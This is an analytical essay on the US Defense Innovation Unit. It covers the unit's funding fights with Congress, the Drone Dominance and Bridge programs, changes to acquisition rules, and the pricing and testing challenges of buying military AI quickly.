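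Some companies that have won production orders now face another gap, which CNAS's *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay by Brian Katz, calls the "second valley of death". These companies sell the military tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment a year, but someone has to find the money again each year. To grow into a large supplier, a company needs a program of record, with its own line in the five-year plan and $100 million or more over several years. Katz reports that startups received 1.3 percent of the Pentagon's contract obligations in 2025, double their share a year earlier.

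Katz's explanation is close to Shah's. The commanders who like a new product rarely control long-term budgets, and the program offices that do have existing purchases to protect. Because new products seldom get new money, buying one usually means spending less on something else, whose supporters in the services and Congress can block the change. Katz wants the Pentagon to name an official responsible for each product once it reaches production. He also wants Congress to provide temporary funding, followed by a decision to expand, delay or stop the purchase.

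Katz works for Vannevar, a venture-backed defense company that would benefit from longer commitments. His diagnosis is still convincing, but longer commitments may not suit every product. Beck told Congress that some technologies now need updates within weeks or even days. A five-year commitment to one model of drone could leave the military with thousands of obsolete aircraft. It would be safer for a service to commit money to a type of equipment and keep making companies compete to supply it, but then no single company would have the certainty Katz wants.

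### Bridge and Drone Dominance

DIU launched its Bridge Program in August 2026 to deal with obstacles other than contracting. In his May testimony, West had conceded that "rapid contracting alone is insufficient". A startup may also need access to classified facilities, approval to run its software on military networks, and somewhere to test its product.

Bridge's first project concerns security clearances, which companies need to join the classified conversations where they could learn what the military needs. Under the plan described in Vincent (2026), *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, companies in a chosen field will tell DIU about their technology, for example by sharing a product roadmap. DIU will give those it accepts a low-cost prototype contract and sponsor them for a facility clearance, which it will hold for them for more than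 a year. The Pentagon's security agency still decides who qualifies, and it says a new process has already cut the time these clearances take to a fifth or a sixth of what it was. In September DIU was still weeks away from inviting applications, so it is too early to judge Bridge by its results. Even if Bridge works, it will not add funding for production to anyone's budget.

Drone Dominance goes straight to production orders. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 to buy cheap one-way attack drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly and score the drones, and the companies with the highest scores get the largest orders. Each round is supposed to bring bigger orders and lower prices.

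The Pentagon has already lowered its drone target and raised the final price it expects to pay. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* gives the original plan as about 340,000 drones over two years, with the price per drone falling from $5,000 to $2,300. By June 2026, a Department of War statement put the target at more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and the final price at about $3,000.

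Deliveries from the first Gauntlet were late. The Pentagon had planned to order 30,000 drones and receive them all within about five months. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that the program's public tracker listed 22,320 drones in late August, and that companies had delivered 13,440 of them, or 60 percent. Only three of the 11 companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. The likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, because US law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Russia and Ukraine rely on. Faster contracting can't fix the shortage, although large orders may persuade suppliers to build factories.

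The drones improved quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent flew 10 kilometers. In the second, held in Colorado, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more drones.

The largest orders went to young companies. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports orders for 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, both founded in 2023. Neros, which drone racers started, has won roughly $100 million in orders through the program and was the first company to complete its deliveries from the first Gauntlet. This is the best evidence so far for Shah's view that startups will respond if the Pentagon places real orders quickly. Perennial is a less typical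 startup because its founder, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google.

It is less clear that the price has fallen as promised. Dividing the $100 million by the roughly 18,400 drones in Neros's known orders gives around $5,400 each, though the money may also cover other equipment. DIU says the drones in the second round are cheaper than those in the first.

The Pentagon has bought more through other channels. In November it announced that its office for unmanned systems, which West now runs, had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East during the year for about $782 million. More than 24,000 were defenses against drones, and about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). By West's test, these deliveries count as transitions regardless of the type of contract used.

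Drone Dominance depends on about $1.1 billion from a one-time spending law, which let DIU place orders without waiting for a service to plan a budget line. The last competition is due to finish in the fall of 2027. To keep buying after that, the services will need to find money in their own budgets, and planning for fiscal 2028 is already well advanced.

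## Congress, money and whether the reform lasted

Congress controls DIU's money, and in 2016 the House Armed Services Committee tried to cut off most of it. The Pentagon had requested $30 million in fiscal 2017 for the research program that housed DIUx, plus $14.7 million to run the office. In its draft of the annual defense authorization bill, the committee cut the $30 million to zero. President Obama threatened to veto the bill, partly because of that cut, according to FedScoop's *Obama threatens veto of defense bill over tech outpost funding*.

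### The fight over DIUx

One of the committee's subcommittees liked the idea of reaching out to technology companies, but objected that DIUx was too focused on one region and was getting too much money too early. It also complained that DIUx was courting companies without removing the barriers that kept them away. Defense Daily's *House Authorizers Criticize DIUx Effort For Not Tackling ‘Traditional’ Barriers To Entry* names two of these barriers, lengthy contracting and the failure to move technology into regular use. Shah makes much the same complaint about the Pentagon. When Carter relaunched DIUx that May, he replaced its leadership and announced a second office in Boston.

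In the final law, Congress settled for withholding part of the money until Carter sent it a report. Press accounts agree that the hold covered 75 percent of DIUx's research funds but differ on its operating funds. FedScoop's *Three-quarters of DIUx funding under fire in authorization bill* puts the hold on operating funds at 20 percent, while Nextgov's *DIUx moving forward in Austin as Congress tightens leash* and Federal News Network both put it at 25 percent. The lower figure may come from the House bill, which would have let DIUx spend no more than 80 percent of its funds before reporting. Federal News Network also says Congress withheld 20 percent of DIUx's total funds, which doesn't fit the other numbers. If Congress had approved the full request, the hold would have covered about $26 million of $45 million, or nearly three-fifths.

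Congress wanted a charter, staffing plans, measures of effectiveness and a justification for any new offices. It also wanted to know how DIUx would avoid duplicating the work of DARPA, the military laboratories and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the intelligence agencies. The lawmakers who settled the final text called themselves "cautiously optimistic", but they complained that some of DIUx's customers, such as Special Operations Command, already had their own ways to buy new technology. They also thought Pentagon leaders were expanding DIUx before finding out whether its recent changes worked.

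Shah has blamed the opposition on petty grievances, disbelief and entrenched interests. There is some evidence of entrenched interests. In October 2016 Anish Goel, who worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that Carter "flew over all the labs" on the way to San Francisco and ignored their work. But Congress also had good reasons for its questions, and later evidence supported two of its concerns. It asked how DIUx would measure its effectiveness, and eight years later DIU still had no measurable targets for its main goal. It also doubted that DIUx could get technology into regular use, and in CNAS's *DIU 3.0* (2024) Beck conceded that the military had rarely adopted DIU's prototypes widely enough to affect its most important war plans.

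Shah was more accommodating at the time. According to Federal News Network, he had welcomed criticism from Congress and accepted its right to check that DIUx spent defense money well. Ben FitzGerald, then at the Center for a New American Security, thought the hold could even help by forcing DIUx to plan. He worried more about stopgap funding laws, which keep the government open but stop agencies from starting new programs.

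*Pentagon budget maintains support for tech innovation* (Mehta, 2017) reports that the Trump administration's first budget, in May 2017, proposed more money for DIUx. But the office's money for the current year was running out. In July Shah warned the Pentagon of a shortfall, and General Paul Selva, the country's second-ranking officer, told Congress that the Pentagon had placed "tremendous demands" on the office. Defense Daily's *DoD To Seek Funding Shift To Shore Up Innovation Unit* reports that the Pentagon planned to ask permission to move money from elsewhere.

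In August the new defense secretary, Jim Mattis, had a private dinner in California with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. Andreessen told Mattis that DIUx was the most valuable thing to come out of the Pentagon in decades. The next day Mattis said of the office, "I don't embrace it; I enthusiastically embrace it."

Axios' *Saving a key bridge between Pentagon, Silicon Valley from the axe*, which draws on *Unit X*, credits the two men with persuading the administration not to close DIUx. Their support may well have mattered, because DIUx was closely tied to Carter and the previous administration. But the Pentagon had proposed a larger budget in May and was looking for extra money in July, so DIUx's survival probably did not depend on one dinner.

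### From $30 million to $1 billion

The Biden administration requested $120 million for DIU for fiscal 2024, and House appropriators proposed more than $1 billion. Senate appropriators were doubtful. Thomas (2023), in *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*, reports that they thought the Pentagon already had enough legal authority to buy flexibly and feared that buying faster would mean bypassing cost controls.

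The House largely won. The figures below cover research funding for DIU and two smaller programs, one that connects the military with universities and startups and one that funds young hardware companies. Those through fiscal 2024 come from GAO, and those for fiscal 2026 come from the tables in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*.

| Fiscal year | Annual funding | One-time funding |
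|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $87 million | – |
| 2023 | $185 million | – |
| 2024 | $983 million | – |
| 2026 | $430 million | $1,061 million |

Excluding the two smaller programs, DIU's research funding in fiscal 2024 was about $946 million, roughly 30 times the amount the House committee had tried to eliminate in 2016. Most of the increase came from a new $589 million account for "fielding", which can pay for testing, procurement and changes to a product already in production. The account partly removes the divide between research and procurement money that leaves successful prototypes without funding for production.

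DIU's annual funding then fell by more than half, but one-time money brought its total for fiscal 2026 to about $1.5 billion, about 50% more than in 2024. Annual funding is the better guide to whether the reform will last, because Congress may not pass another one-time law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that stopgap laws do not extend one-time funding, and that officials had committed only half of the Pentagon's one-time money nearly a year after Congress provided it.

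The Pentagon is partly responsible for this dependence. For fiscal 2026 it requested only $48 million in annual research funding for DIU and relied on the one-time law for the rest. Congress added $381 million in regular funding that the Pentagon had not requested, whereas in 2016 the Pentagon was defending DIUx's budget against Congress.

Congress assigned about $291 million of the $430 million to particular purposes, including $40 million for mass-producing longer-range drones, $20 million for a reusable hypersonic aircraft and $4 million for a small electric boat. The money must be awarded through competitions or go to programs that have won them before. Even so, choosing the purposes in advance fits poorly with DIU's practice of letting companies propose the solution.

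For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists more than $1.7 billion for DIU and a separate program that helps new products into production. That would more than triple the roughly $505 million in annual research funding that the two received under the fiscal 2026 act. The plan may not become law in this form, because the committee approved the bill 34 to 27 on party lines, according to MeriTalk, and Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The House has passed a stopgap law that runs to December 11, 2026, and this raises FitzGerald's old worry about new projects.

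### Who DIU answers to

DIU's place in the Pentagon has also changed. Shah reported directly to the defense secretary, which helped when another office was blocking a project. In 2018 the Pentagon made DIU permanent but moved it down a level, under the undersecretary for research and engineering. In April 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin hired Beck from Apple and had DIU report directly to the secretary again. Congress put that reporting line into law that December.

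Beck left in 2025, during Trump's second term. In January 2026 Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon's innovation offices under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and undersecretary for research and engineering. Hegseth made DIU a "field activity", a more formal status that, according to West, gives it durable authority. West also told Congress that DIU's work was "aligned to the strategic direction" of Michael's office. DIU therefore still answers to the secretary but takes its broad direction from the office that supervised it between 2018 and 2023.

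West did not stay long either. Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*, reported in October that he was leaving temporarily to run the Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems. His deputy, Travis Metz, a former venture investor who has also led Drone Dominance, became acting director. An official told Vincent that Metz would report directly to Hegseth, so the reporting line that Congress wrote into law has so far survived the reorganization and two changes of director.

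DIU's purpose has narrowed, though. West cut its seven technology portfolios to three, focused on drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that connect sensors to weapons). This concentrates a small staff on an urgent need. But Shah's argument was about commercial technology in general, and it's hard to see where a project on energy, or another moving map for pilots, would now fit.

### New rules for contracts, old rules for money

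The Pentagon has turned DIU's method into general policy. In a March 2025 memorandum, Hegseth made CSOs and other transaction agreements the default way to buy software. In April, Trump ordered the Pentagon, through Executive Order 14265, to prefer commercial products and use these agreements more. The Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy kept that default for software.

A later president or secretary could reverse all three quickly. Laws are harder to undo, and Congress had already made the prototype power permanent in section 815. Its authorization act for fiscal 2026 added the restriction on noncommercial purchases and made it easier for DIU to award prizes directly, which DIU uses as another way to attract companies. West told Congress that in 2025 DIU helped launch a $100 million prize contest for software that directs groups of autonomous machines, the largest the Pentagon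 had ever offered.

Congress has been much less willing to change the rules for moving money. The Army wanted to be able to shift up to $50 million between procurement programs during the year without going to Congress, up from $15 million. For example, it would currently need approval from Congress to move $30 million from a delayed radio program to a successful new drone, but under its proposal it generally would not.

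Appropriators turned the Army down. In the explanation published with the fiscal 2026 act, they say that the Pentagon already has enough flexibility and that their reviews are often slow because they have to wait for the Pentagon to justify its requests. They let the Army combine 13 budget lines, which gives it more room to move money within the combined lines, but they called larger changes "premature" and discouraged the Pentagon from proposing them again.

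Their caution is understandable. If the Army can move money quickly to one startup, it can also take it quickly from another, and investors would have to allow for that risk. But the refusal leaves the main cause of the valley of death in place.

### Have the buying offices changed?

There is little evidence so far that the new orders have changed how most Pentagon offices buy. The armed services had already created offices similar to DIU before 2025, including the Air Force's AFWERX and the Navy's NavalX. The large rise in other transaction agreements also came before the orders.

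The best evidence since then is scattered. The Pentagon's AI office signed its 2025 prototype agreements with large AI companies without going through DIU. DIU has handed its Blue UAS List of approved commercial drones to the agency that oversees defense contracts. West says the Pentagon is also expanding a program in which contracting staff learn DIU's process by working on real purchases. But West was defending his office before Congress, and he didn't say how many of those trainees had changed how their own offices buy.

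A newsletter analysis of purchasing data found that the shift to commercial buying had stalled. In their statement on the fiscal 2027 bill, Senate appropriators still complained of the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology. Appropriators also worry about recent cuts to the acquisition workforce. Other transaction agreements depend heavily on experienced staff, so an office that loses its best negotiators may go back to standard contracts, even if those are not supposed to be the default.

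Shah has said that DIUx will have succeeded if the Pentagon can one day close it because it has adopted DIUx's methods. DIU has not met that test, and the Pentagon now relies on it for more than it did in 2016, including large drone orders. For fiscal 2027 the House Armed Services Committee has proposed requiring DIU to work with the services' main acquisition officials to identify their most urgent problems. Congress had not passed that year's authorization act when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed it in September.

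The test may be too strict, because successful government offices rarely close and DIU has taken on new work. A fairer test would be whether an armed service can take a commercial product from a stated problem to steady production without DIU's staff or one-time money. The drone list is a small example of a handover, but it only covers choosing products and doesn't pay for them. The AI agreements show that another office can sign a contract quickly, but as of spring 2026 they had not shown that such a contract leads to a large and lasting purchase.

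### Price, testing and the cost of delay

Making the fast contract the default also makes its weaknesses matter more. Appropriators support faster buying, but they warn in the explanation of the fiscal 2026 act that delivering ineffective weapons quickly at exorbitant prices "will not serve the warfighter well". This concern is especially serious for military AI, whose price and quality can be hard to judge.

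Officials can check the price of an ordinary laptop against the market, but an AI system adapted to secret networks may have no market price. Without the company's cost data, they can compare its price only with rival bids. They may not get another chance to do that, since the production rule lets them skip a second competition. Once troops have trained on the software and connected their own data to it, changing suppliers is expensive, so the company can ask for a higher price.

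Software that picks out vehicles in aerial footage is harder to test than the range of a drone. It may work well over desert and badly over forest, and officials may need thousands of images to find a rare but dangerous mistake. The goals that officials and the company agree on for a prototype may not cover such cases. Kirchhoff told Axios that people must remain in control, but also that advance permission for machines to act may replace strict rules requiring a person to approve each step. If that happens, fewer people will be able to catch an error before it does harm.

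Supporters of faster buying reply that delay is dangerous too. Appropriators themselves call the rapid innovation on both sides in Ukraine an "urgent warning" to the United States. While officials test a new system, troops have to fight with the old one, which also makes mistakes. Untested technology can also reach combat despite a slow process, as it did when Shah's squadron brought its own handheld maps.

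This reply is convincing for a moving map or a cheap drone, where a failure usually does little harm and the next version can fix it. It is much weaker for software that helps choose targets, because the same error would be in every copy and could kill civilians or friendly troops. A few months of difficult testing is worth the delay for such software, unless troops urgently need it.

Testing can also be fast. AI systems could go through trials like those in Drone Dominance, with unfamiliar terrain, jamming and deliberate attempts to fool the software. Officials would need to write those trials into the prototype agreement before signing it, and keep enough skilled testers to run them.
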